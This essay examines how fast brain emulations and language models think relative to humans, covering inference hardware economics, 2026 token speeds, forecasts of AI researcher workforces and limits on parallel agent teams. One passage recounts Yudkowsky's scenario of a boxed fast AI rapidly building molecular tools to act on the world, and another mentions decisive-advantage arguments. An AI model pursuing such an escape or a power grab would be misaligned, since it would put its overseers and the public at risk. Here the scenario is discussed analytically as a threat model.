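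Commenters replied that anyone who could build this brain could also build much better computers, and that a mind with centuries to spare could learn to divide its programs among many chips. This answers much of the objection, but not for programs that have to run in sequence. By the switching-rate argument, a computer runs ten million cycles between two spikes in a person's brain, but only 1,000 between two spikes in a mind that uses 1,000 cycles per spike. Sequential programs therefore help a fast mind much less, relative to its own thinking, than they help a person.

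Other commenters worried about loneliness. One thought that dealing with people who seemed so slow might drive the mind insane, and another compared months of programming in those conditions to solitary confinement.

Gwern approaches the same problem through a chamber from the anime *Dragon Ball Z*, in which two people live for a year while one day passes outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for this 365-fold speedup. Nobody inside can send or receive anything until the year is up, so a researcher whose hard drive fails, or who needs the answer to one email, may lose most of the year. Without colleagues to criticise their work, people follow dead ends or reinvent what another field already knows. They also age, so someone who earned a dozen PhDs in a few weeks of outside time would have spent the best years of their life in what amounts to a prison.

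The chamber would be useful mainly in races. A hedge fund might pay millions for a year of research before the market opened. A software company might send in its programmers to clear a backlog, but it would still have to test and deliver the new features at normal speed. Gwern expects the benefit to shrink as work becomes more concrete, and thinks a world with such chambers would look much like ours.

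An emulation would avoid most of these drawbacks. It could stay in contact with the outside world, however slowly, and switch to another task while it waited. If it had nothing useful to do, it could slow to normal speed, which would also address the worry about loneliness. It would not age, and other people would maintain its power stations and chip factories. Gwern suspects that sceptics who see little value in fast minds are really picturing the chamber. That criticism seems fair for mathematics, programming or writing, but less so for work that depends on experiments.

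Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a fast mind would begin by making itself faster tools. He compared it to a human civilisation locked in a box that could act on the outside world only through mechanical arms moving a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its people would put all their effort into finding the quickest way to build better arms. Physics allows tools to move faster than human hands, and the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular machines that could make more than a million movements per second. Yudkowsky imagined a mind reaching that technology in about a week by ordering custom proteins from laboratories. At a speedup of a million, that week would last more than 19,000 subjective years, most of them spent waiting for deliveries. The scenario also assumes that the proteins work with almost no trial and error.

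### Whether a faster mind is more intelligent

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of runaway growth. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI designs a more intelligent successor. In a speed explosion, each generation designs faster hardware and then does the next round of design at the new speed. Chalmers argues that either could in principle happen without the other.

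He quotes a version of the speed explosion that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of work, and that AI systems at human level take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The second also takes two subjective years, but only one year on the outside clock, and the third takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After twenty doublings, the speed has increased a millionfold and only about two minutes of the four years remain. In this calculation, the speed becomes infinite at the end of the four years, which Chalmers notes is physically impossible. The calculation also assumes that chip manufacturing speeds up as much as chip design. The designers have the same kinds of ideas throughout, only faster, because nothing in the calculation improves how well they think.

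*Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's 2012 response to Chalmers, compares how a speedup looks from inside and outside a society of emulated minds. If the minds and their virtual world run on the same hardware, and that hardware becomes a million times faster, the inhabitants notice nothing. They still need as many subjective years to solve a problem, but outsiders now receive within hours answers that used to take centuries.

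Whether the society has become more intelligent therefore depends on whether one measures by its own clock or the outside world's. For a rival, the outside clock matters. A competitor who can think for a subjective month before anyone else finishes a sentence has a large advantage, even with ordinary ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a strong lead in only one or two abilities may be decisive, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered.

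Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce the deepest differences between minds. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a speedup of a million, those thousand years would pass in less than nine hours. The dog would very likely not discover arithmetic, because it cannot write down what it has learned or state a problem precisely enough to return to it later.

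People can do both, so the dog is a poor guide to what a fast human could achieve. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe several ways to imagine a superior AI. One compares present knowledge with that of a civilisation centuries ahead, and another compares humans with another species. A fast human mind could plausibly make centuries of progress, at least where thought alone is enough. It would still have a human's working memory and blind spots. Nobody knows whether some ideas are as far beyond people as arithmetic is beyond dogs, but if they are, a fast human mind might never reach them, even with the extra time.

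### Whether a fast mind feels more time pass

Subjective years measure how many steps of thought a mind completes, and whether more steps mean more experience is disputed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a court sentencing an emulation to four years in prison. At a speedup of 1,000, four years of outside time would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would take a day and a half of outside time. They formulate a principle that subjective duration is what counts whenever the length of an experience matters morally, but they do not argue for it.

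Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), rejects this kind of principle for pleasure and pain. Mistakenly believing that a six-minute pain lasted five minutes does not make the pain any less bad. So if subjective duration matters, it must be because of how time feels as it passes. An emulation that always ran fast would probably not feel time passing slowly, because its own pace would seem normal.

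According to one theory, time feels slow when people notice that outside events are slow compared with their own thoughts. This would explain why a driver whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour remembered a few seconds as five minutes. Mogensen finds the theory attractive, but sees no reason why faster thoughts alone should make a pain worse. The theory also implies that emulations in a virtual world that runs as fast as they do, like Hutter's insiders, would notice no mismatch.

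Another theory links the experience of time to how finely the senses divide it. People stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes per second, but some insects can see flicker at 200 or more. Mogensen doubts that this matters for welfare either, though he admits he cannot rule out a better theory. He notes in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience* that the research group Rethink Priorities has used flicker rates to help decide how much weight to give the welfare of different animals, and digital minds would be a far more extreme case.

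A commenter on *Welfare and felt duration*, a forum post about the paper, defended the opposite view with an example of two identical brains that go through exactly the same physical events, one at twice the speed and in half the time. Every thought and cry of pain in one also occurs in the other, so it is hard to see why the faster brain should have suffered only half as much. Mogensen's position requires some reason to count time on the outside clock as well as the events themselves. For a mind sped up a million times, the two views differ on whether an hour of pain on the outside clock counts as one hour or as 114 years.

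## How fast language models run on the chips of 2026

Nobody has built a fast brain emulation, but language models already do some of the thinking that people do, and anyone can time them. In ordinary use they write roughly twenty times faster than a person speaks. The fastest systems of 2026 write hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person speaks, although the very fastest run smaller and less capable models. Even these fall short of the 10,000-fold speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares derived from the switching rate of transistors.

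### One token at a time

A language model takes a text and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The computer picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Engineers call each run a forward pass. Each pass takes the token from the previous pass as input, so it cannot start until that pass has finished. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 passes in a row, however many chips the operator uses. Reading a question is much quicker because all of the question's tokens are available from the start and the model can process them in parallel.

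The steps within each pass also run in sequence, because a large model has around 100 layers and each layer needs the output of the one before. Most of a layer's work is matrix multiplication, in which the computer multiplies the numbers that represent the text so far by large tables of fixed numbers set during training, called the model's weights or parameters.

Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, based his 2024 objection to clock-speed comparisons on this structure. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he pointed out that a chip does nothing useful in one tick. On Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, fetching a number from the nearest store on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to keep the chip's circuits busy takes about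 100 microseconds. With 100 layers and at least two multiplications in a row in each, a token takes

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds

which allows 50 tokens per second. Erdil called this not too far from human reading speed, but it is about nine times as fast as most people read.

His calculation assumes the operator wants to use the chip efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing 1,100 tokens per second. A single A100 could not reach that speed with a large model, because it would also have to fetch the weights from memory. Still, the figure of 50 tokens per second depended more on economics than on the speed of the circuits.

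### Where the time goes

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models these delays more fully. If a language model fits on one chip, a pass takes as long as reading the weights from memory or doing the arithmetic, whichever is slower. Suppose the model has N weights of p bytes each, and each second the chip can read B bytes and perform C FLOP. Reading the weights takes pN/B seconds. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the arithmetic for b users at once takes 2Nb/C seconds.

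Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. If each weight takes one byte, an H100 chip serving one user needs 21 milliseconds per token to read the weights from memory but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Because the chip can use each weight for every user once it has read it, the operator can serve about 300 users at once before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each user then gets about 47 tokens per second.

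Dividing the weights among several chips shortens the reading, because each chip reads only its share. But the chips then have to combine their partial results after every matrix multiplication, which typically happens four times per layer. In Erdil's simplest version, a message between two chips takes one microsecond, and a model with L layers on n chips needs

8L(√n − 1) microseconds + pN/nB

per token. The table applies this formula to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, with two bytes per weight.

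| H100 chips | Reading weights | Combining results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

Adding chips beyond 26 makes the language model slower. The real optimum depends on details this version leaves out, such as the time a chip takes to start each calculation, but Erdil's full model has a similar peak.

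Depth slows a model more than width does. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the shortest possible time per token. Doubling the width of each layer quadruples the number of weights but lengthens that time by only about 60%. For models of the usual proportions, the time grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Designers can also remove some of the waiting by running the two halves of each layer side by side, as Google's PaLM models did. This can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two.

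Better chips of the same kind bring limited gains in speed. Erdil calculates that doubling the memory's speed shortens the time per token by at most 20% when the text is short. For Llama 3 70B at one byte per weight, he gets a top speed of 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the later H100.

Speculative decoding, a software technique, increases speed more by producing more than one token per pass of the large model. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as it would read a question. If the large model assigns a guess probability p and the small model assigns it probability q, the program keeps the guess when p is at least as large as q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution,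 so the final text has exactly the same statistics as if the large model had written every token. If the large model accepts 80% of guesses, five guesses yield about 3.4 tokens per pass. Erdil finds that the technique can roughly double the speed after accounting for the small model's running time.

### Why faster tokens cost more

To run a model faster, an operator has to divide it among more chips and let fewer users share them. Erdil notes that if signals between chips took no time, an operator could quadruple the speed by doubling the cost per token, and could repeat this indefinitely. With real delays, the chips spend more of their time waiting as their number grows. The amount of data they exchange also grows with the number of users, so the operator has to serve fewer people at once, and each user pays for more idle hardware.

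By Erdil's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model from Meta, eight H100s at $2 an hour each can serve 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The highest speed he finds is 122 tokens per second, for a single user on 48 chips, at about $220 per million tokens. Twice the speed therefore costs about 170 times as much per token. Few customers would want exactly this setup, because sharing the chips with a handful of other users would cut the price several-fold and reduce the speed only slightly.

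Sharing works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* describes one that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. For one user, the chips need to read only those 49 billion, but different users' tokens need different weights. If each token uses a random 1/33 of the experts, a group of 100 users needs about 95% of them on every pass. The chips then have to read nearly the whole model, which slows down every user's tokens.

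Long conversations also raise the cost, because the model reads stored data about every earlier token each time it writes a new one. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, Erdil calculates that a conversation of 100,000 tokens makes the model read an extra 36 gigabytes per new token. On H100s, the time spent reading this data from memory alone costs about $6 per million tokens. Each user has a different conversation, so sharing the chips among users doesn't reduce this cost.

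To make his model fit the prices and speeds on sale in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to customers rises with about the cube of its speed, so a token at twice the speed would be worth eight times as much. OpenAI now sells the same model at several speeds. In its *GPT-6 Astra* price list, jobs that can wait cost half the Standard rate and Fast mode costs double. On its *Flagship models* page, Ultrafast, the quickest mode, costs three times the Standard rate for the GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027, and six times after that. Customers evidently pay for speed, but the Ultrafast price is a poor guide to what the hardware costs because it doubles on a set date.

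### The speeds of 2026

Ordinary service is still close to Erdil's 50 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 750 tokens per second in Ultrafast mode, up to 14 times its Standard speed, which implies a Standard speed of around 54. The DeepSeek model runs at 78, and NVIDIA says today's most popular AI agents run at about 60. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* assumes that users expect at least 35, which is more than six times reading speed. Operators could run these models faster, but they earn more by sharing the chips among many users.

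OpenAI's 750 tokens per second come from hardware made by Cerebras, a company that turns a whole silicon wafer into a single chip instead of cutting it into dozens. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory next to its processors, so the weights never have to leave the chip. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains the layout using Kimi K3, an open model with 3 trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, or about 16 gigabytes for each of the 93 layers. Each wafer holds one or two layers, and the whole model needs 59 wafers.

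A token passes from wafer to wafer, and each hop takes about 2 microseconds. While one wafer works on one user's token, the others work on other users' tokens, so the wafers stay busy without making anyone wait. Cerebras says models of this size run at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more. At that rate, each token takes 0.5 to 1 millisecond, including about 0.12 milliseconds for the 58 hops.

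GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI models, have also become faster. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that Astra's Ultrafast mode, running on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, generates tokens up to eight times faster than its Standard mode. If Astra's Standard speed is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast reaches about 430 tokens per second. Erdil calculated a top speed of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of its time, on H100 GPUs.

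The best independent measurement is of Groq 3 LPX, an Nvidia system of 256 small chips that keep all their data in on-chip memory. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, timed it running Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized Google model with 31 billion weights. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of input, and almost the same with 10,000. In Nvidia's own test on programming questions, the median was 4,767 tokens per second, and the system generated a fifth of the answers at more than 5,500.

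Most of the gain comes from cutting the delay between chips. In many systems, a chip that needs data has to request it, wait for another chip to confirm that it is ready, and sometimes wait for a free connection. When answers are short and there are few users, this can take longer than the calculation. For Groq 3 LPX, software schedules every transfer to the exact clock tick before the program starts, so chips send results without requests or confirmations. A chip can also send the first part of a result while still calculating the rest. Nvidia has published only a projection for a model of 2 trillion weights, which would run partly on this system and partly on GPUs.

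The chip company Taalas has gone furthest, reaching about 17,000 tokens per second by wiring a small model's weights permanently into the chip. Larger models may soon match Groq's figure. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports a target of up to 3,000 tokens per second for a cloud service that combines Cerebras wafers with GPUs.

### Comparing tokens with speech

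People speak at about 150 words per minute and read silently at about 240. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 3.3 tokens per second for speech and 5.3 for reading.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Multiple of speaking speed | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 54 | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras | up to 750 | 225 | 140 |
| Models with trillions of weights, Cerebras | 1,000 to 2,000 | 300 to 600 | 190 to 375 |
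| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 1,000 | 640 |
| Small model, Taalas | 17,000 | 5,100 | 3,200 |

These ratios compare how fast models and people produce or take in words, but the amount of thought behind each word varies. A person may think for an hour before writing one sentence. Most leading models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning is often much longer than the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore includes a measure of the wait before the answer begins, including reasoning time. If a model reasons for 10,000 tokens, that wait is about three minutes at 54 tokens per second and 13 seconds at 750.

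Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that the model used 42 million tokens on the firm's tests, while the median for comparable models was 62 million. At equal token rates, it would finish in about a third less time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* guide also reports that the model gets stronger results than earlier models with substantially fewer tokens.

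Some of a model's thinking does not appear in its tokens. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. As models do more thinking per token, comparisons based on tokens increasingly understate their speed.

Counting sequential steps gives a second comparison, which happens to agree with the first. A person speaks a token about every 0.3 seconds. If each firing takes three milliseconds, neurons can fire about 100 times in a row in that time, close to the 93 layers a token passes through in Kimi K3. On this basis, a model of that depth running at 1,000 tokens per second would be about 300 times faster than a person. But nobody knows whether one layer does as much useful work as one round of firing.

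Erdil prefers to compare total arithmetic, which makes the models look much slower. In 2024 he estimated that a leading model needed 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token, so the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP/s could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. The DeepSeek model needs about 10^11 FLOP per token. At 78 tokens per second, it uses less than 1% of the brain's computing power and writes over 20 times faster than people talk. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which models of that time thought faster than humans. That seems too strong. Total arithmetic is a good measure of how much work a machine can do, but someone waiting for an answer cares how soon it arrives, and a model can draft a competent page long before a person could.

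A model's speed relative to people depends on the standard of work required, and a task it can barely do may take it longer than it takes an expert. Erdil gave chess as a counterexample when a commenter on his article suggested that a trained AI system that can do a task at human level can also do it much faster than a human. In 1997, a chess program on a home computer could beat a beginner instantly, but to match the best players it needed orders of magnitude more time to think than they had.

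### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, which lets us compare people and machines in bits rather than words. A fast typist, for example, enters about 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. By the same measure, a token carries about 4 bits, and a model that writes 750 tokens per second produces 3,000 bits per second, or 300 times the human rate.

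For writing, comparing bits is the same as comparing words in another unit, and it has the same weakness. A chess player who spends twenty minutes choosing among thirty legal moves produces about 5 bits, though the brain is busy throughout. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate also leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and reach for things, and that including them would raise the rate a great deal. He found the argument much more convincing for deliberate tasks. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore describes how quickly people can express decisions, and is a poor measure of how much computing those decisions take.

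### How much faster whole tasks become

Generating tokens faster shortens only the part of a task that the model spends writing. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes Cerebras's own test on GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as writing legal briefs and building financial models. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times faster than Standard, although it generates tokens up to 14 times faster. If it ran at full speed throughout, about 12% of Standard's time went to steps that did not speed up, such as running programs and waiting for the network. Even instant token generation would then make the tasks only about nine times faster.

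Er also compared GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast with Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on 2,500 specialist exam questions. Sol took 11 hours and Fable took more than 78, about seven times as long, although Sol generated tokens 11 times as fast. Differences in how many tokens each model used could explain part of the mismatch between these two ratios.

OpenAI's researchers describe a similar change in their own work. They used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and they expect Ultrafast to let them run several rounds in a working day. That gain is large, but much smaller than the increase in token speed.

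### How far dedicated hardware could go

Present machines are still far slower than physics requires. One hop between Cerebras wafers takes 2 microseconds, in which light travels 600 metres, although the machines could stand a few metres apart. Reading weights is no longer the main obstacle. According to NVIDIA, each Groq 3 chip can read its memory at 150 terabytes per second. Together, 256 of them could read all of Gemma's weights, at two bytes each, in under 2 microseconds, but a token takes about 290 microseconds. Rereading the conversation does not explain the difference, since a tenfold longer input left the speed almost unchanged. Most of the time is probably spent on a long series of small calculations and data exchanges, each of which has to wait for earlier ones to finish.

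A commenter on Erdil's 2024 article proposed an extreme design, with a separate multiplying circuit for every weight. Erdil objected that for a model with 10^15 weights, these circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light would need several microseconds to cross that area, so a single clock synchronising all the circuits could tick only about 300,000 times per second. The commenter replied that no engineer would use a single clock. Instead, the circuits would be spread over about 10,000 chips, grouped into clusters that each compute one layer and pass the result to the next over optical links. Erdil suspected that the delay per token would be about the same.

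The layered design helps because a signal has to cross only one layer's circuits at a time. Kimi K3's 3 trillion weights would need as much silicon as about 5 million H100s, or 58 square metres per layer. Laid out flat, a layer would be nearly eight metres wide, and light would cross it in 25 nanoseconds. Four multiplications in a row, with the additions that follow each, would take about another 50 nanoseconds at an H100's clock speed. Ninety-three layers would then take about 7 microseconds, which allows 140,000 tokens per second, about 40,000 times the speed of speech. This rough estimate leaves out several smaller steps. Stacking the circuits, or using simpler ones for half-byte weights, would shorten the distances.

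So circuits of a kind that factories already make could in principle run a large language model faster than the lower of Bostrom's two speedups, at least as measured by speech. Nobody has built such a machine, mainly because of the cost. The commenter, who designs software for AI chips, pointed out that a company can make far more money from the same silicon when each circuit handles many weights in turn. In 2024 he also saw no use for the extra speed, because the models of the time would make a serious mistake or get stuck in a loop within minutes. That objection is much weaker now that companies pay several times the normal price for faster answers. Another drawback of wiring a model into its chip is that replacing it with a better one means making new chips.

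## A data centre full of fast artificial researchers

A company can use the same chips to run a few copies of a language model very fast or many copies at ordinary speed. Forecasts of a rapid takeoff usually assume both, with hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers that each think many times faster than a person. By one measure, the chips in use today already supply that much thinking. How much research it would produce is less clear, because some work has to happen in sequence and large teams waste effort.

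### How many researchers, and how fast

In *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast what a leading language model would be like in 2030. He reasoned that a company with enough chips to train a model also has enough to run many copies of it. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, so the same amount of computation as its training could produce about 9 × 10^11 tokens. Steinhardt took human thinking speed to be 380 words, or about 500 tokens, per minute, so a person would need 3,400 years of nonstop thought to get through as many. For the 2030 model, which he called GPT-2030, he estimated 1.8 million years, with even odds that the figure is between 400,000 and 10 million.

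He expected each copy to think roughly five times as fast as a person, and pictured 1.8 million of them each doing a year's work in 2.4 months. The training chips could run that many copies at that speed only if training had taken 2.4 months. Elsewhere he allowed up to 1.2 years for training. If it took that long, the chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed.

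Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses higher numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". To convey the danger, he asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses, each taking ten mental actions for every one that anyone else takes. Together they would do 500 million years of thinking per calendar year.

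*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a workforce in the most detail, in a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any human, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. By September, it has 300,000 copies of a newer model, each a better AI researcher than any person. These copies run at about 50 times human speed, so about a year of subjective time passes for them every week.

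Genewein and colleagues set a threshold for superintelligence and make no forecast. To meet it, a system must do better in about a year than tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years of work on the same problem, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of expert-years. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited technology could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer. They also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once a large group of humans can add nothing to its performance. They decided against it partly because readers might wrongly conclude that people would have no role left, when people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

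| Version | Copies or people | Speed relative to a human | Years of thinking per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2030 | 300,000 | 5 | 1.5 million |
| Amodei's definition, for each million copies | 1 million | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 million |
| *AI 2027*, March | equal to 50,000 top coders | 30 | 1.5 million |
| *AI 2027*, September | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | tens of thousands | 10 | hundreds of thousands |

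Every workforce in the table does enough work to pass the threshold, but the threshold also requires the system to beat the experts at virtually every kind of task and to focus all that work on a single problem.

### From chips to researcher-years

Steinhardt's years contain no sleep, meals or weekends. A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks puts in 2,000 hours a year, while a computer can run for all 8,760, so one copy at human speed does the hours of about 4.4 people. His 500 tokens per minute are 8.3 per second. A data centre that produces T tokens per second therefore supplies

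T/8.3 × 8,760/2,000

researcher-years per year, if a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated T for most of the newest AI chips in the world. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of its GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, which provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated how fast these chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and corrected the result against 111 real test runs. The estimate depends heavily on how much text the model has in its context.

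| Input per 1,000 tokens written | Tokens per second | People thinking nonstop | People working 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 10.5 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 720 million | 3.2 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 60 million | 260 million |

The bottom row is the closest match for research, because an agent (a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps) has to keep rereading its notes, files and earlier results. Even that row gives nearly nine times as many workers as the world's 30 million software engineers. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold each year, which would bring the bottom row close to 900 million workers by the end of 2026.

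These totals depend on the rate used to convert tokens into human thought. Steinhardt's figure of 380 words per minute describes fleeting, abbreviated inner speech. The psychologist who measured it found that the same thoughts written out as full sentences would come to about 4,200 words per minute. Using that rate would divide every number of people in the table by about eleven.

Actual use of AI also suggests that a token from the models of early 2026 was probably worth a good deal less than a token of skilled thought. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which it converts to about a million tokens of output per employee per day. A person thinking for eight hours at Steinhardt's rate gets through 240,000 tokens. By this arithmetic, every Meta employee had the equivalent of four full-time assistants, which is hard to believe.

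### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Extra copies help only with work that can happen at the same time. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967. If a fraction s of a project has to happen in sequence and N copies share the rest equally, they finish sooner than a single copy by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose that 5% of a project is sequential. Ten copies of a researcher finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred copies 16.8 times, and a thousand copies 19.6 times. The speedup can never exceed 20, because adding copies does not shorten the sequential 5%. If the project would take one researcher ten years, a million researchers at the same speed still need six months. If they all think 50 times faster, and the sequential part consists only of thinking, they need less than four days.

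Amdahl's law applies to one project of fixed size, so it doesn't limit a million copies working on a million unrelated projects. For a single project, it overestimates the speedup because it leaves out the time the copies spend coordinating.

Amdahl's law helps explain why, in *AI 2027*, the 50,000 superfast coders of March 2027 make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times faster than human staff would manage alone. If programming became practically instant but a quarter of the original work did not speed up at all, the formula would give a fourfold gain. *AI 2027* similarly attributes the limited gain to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding.

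Running copies faster reduces their total output. Under Steinhardt's rule, an operator can make a model k² times faster by accepting a k-fold drop in throughput, which means replacing every k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, his 1.8 million copies at five times human speed become 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. Steinhardt gives 360,000 copies at that speed, but that many would do five times as much work as the original workforce, while his rule implies a fifth as much.

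| Job | 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed | 14,400 copies at 125 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million separate tasks of one year each | 2.4 months | 1 year |
| One project of 100 years' work, 5% of it sequential | 1 year | 15 days |
| One chain of reasoning that takes a person 10 years | 2 years | 29 days |

The smaller workforce does a fifth as much thinking in total but finishes either of the single projects about 25 times faster. A company racing to solve one hard problem would want the fast copies, while one selling routine office work would get more done with the larger workforce.

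Steinhardt's rule underestimates how many copies must be given up to reach high speeds, because it assumes that signals between chips take almost no time. With the real delays that Erdil modelled, the last gains in speed require giving up far more copies. Specialised hardware raises the speed at which this happens but does not remove the limit.

Even so, the workforce in *AI 2027* is plausible in terms of computing power. In mid-2027 OpenBrain owns about a fifth of the world's computing power and uses 6% of its share to run 250,000 copies. Each copy runs at 30 times a human speed of ten words per second, or about 400 tokens per second, so together they would produce about 100 million tokens per second. Epoch AI's figures for long inputs imply that the same fraction of the world's chips could have produced 15 million tokens per second at the end of 2025 and could produce about 94 million by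 mid-2027. But those figures assume that each copy runs at only 35 tokens per second or a little more. By Steinhardt's rule, running the copies at 400 would cut the total to somewhat under a third. The scenario therefore overstates what the chips could produce by a factor of three or four, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what a token is worth.

### When more agents help

Amdahl's law gives the amount a perfectly organised team could gain. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured what real teams of agents gain by testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total number of steps.

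They tried four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, every agent could debate with all the others. Hybrid teams had a coordinator, but members could also talk to one another directly. The table gives the worst and best team results for each task, relative to one agent working alone.

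| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Splitting financial analysis among several agents works well. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, and ran out of steps before it had looked deeply into any of them. A coordinator could give each agent a different part of the search.

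Planning in Minecraft does not divide usefully among several agents. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the team spent much of its budget on messages.

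Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent already completed more than 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain and coordination took as much effort as before. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures at a factor of 17 in independent teams but only about 4 in centralised ones, where the coordinator could catch a mistake before it spread. The effect on final results was far smaller, with failure rates about 10 to 30% higher than for a single agent.

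These experiments do not settle what a data centre full of agents could do, because every team had to share one agent's budget. A company with a million chips could not use them all on a single agent, which writes one token at a time, so its realistic alternative to a large team is to leave most of the chips idle or give them unrelated work. A large team could therefore be worth running even if it wasted three quarters of its effort. The Minecraft result is more worrying for large teams, because the extra agents there contributed nothing, and a bigger budget would not obviously change that.

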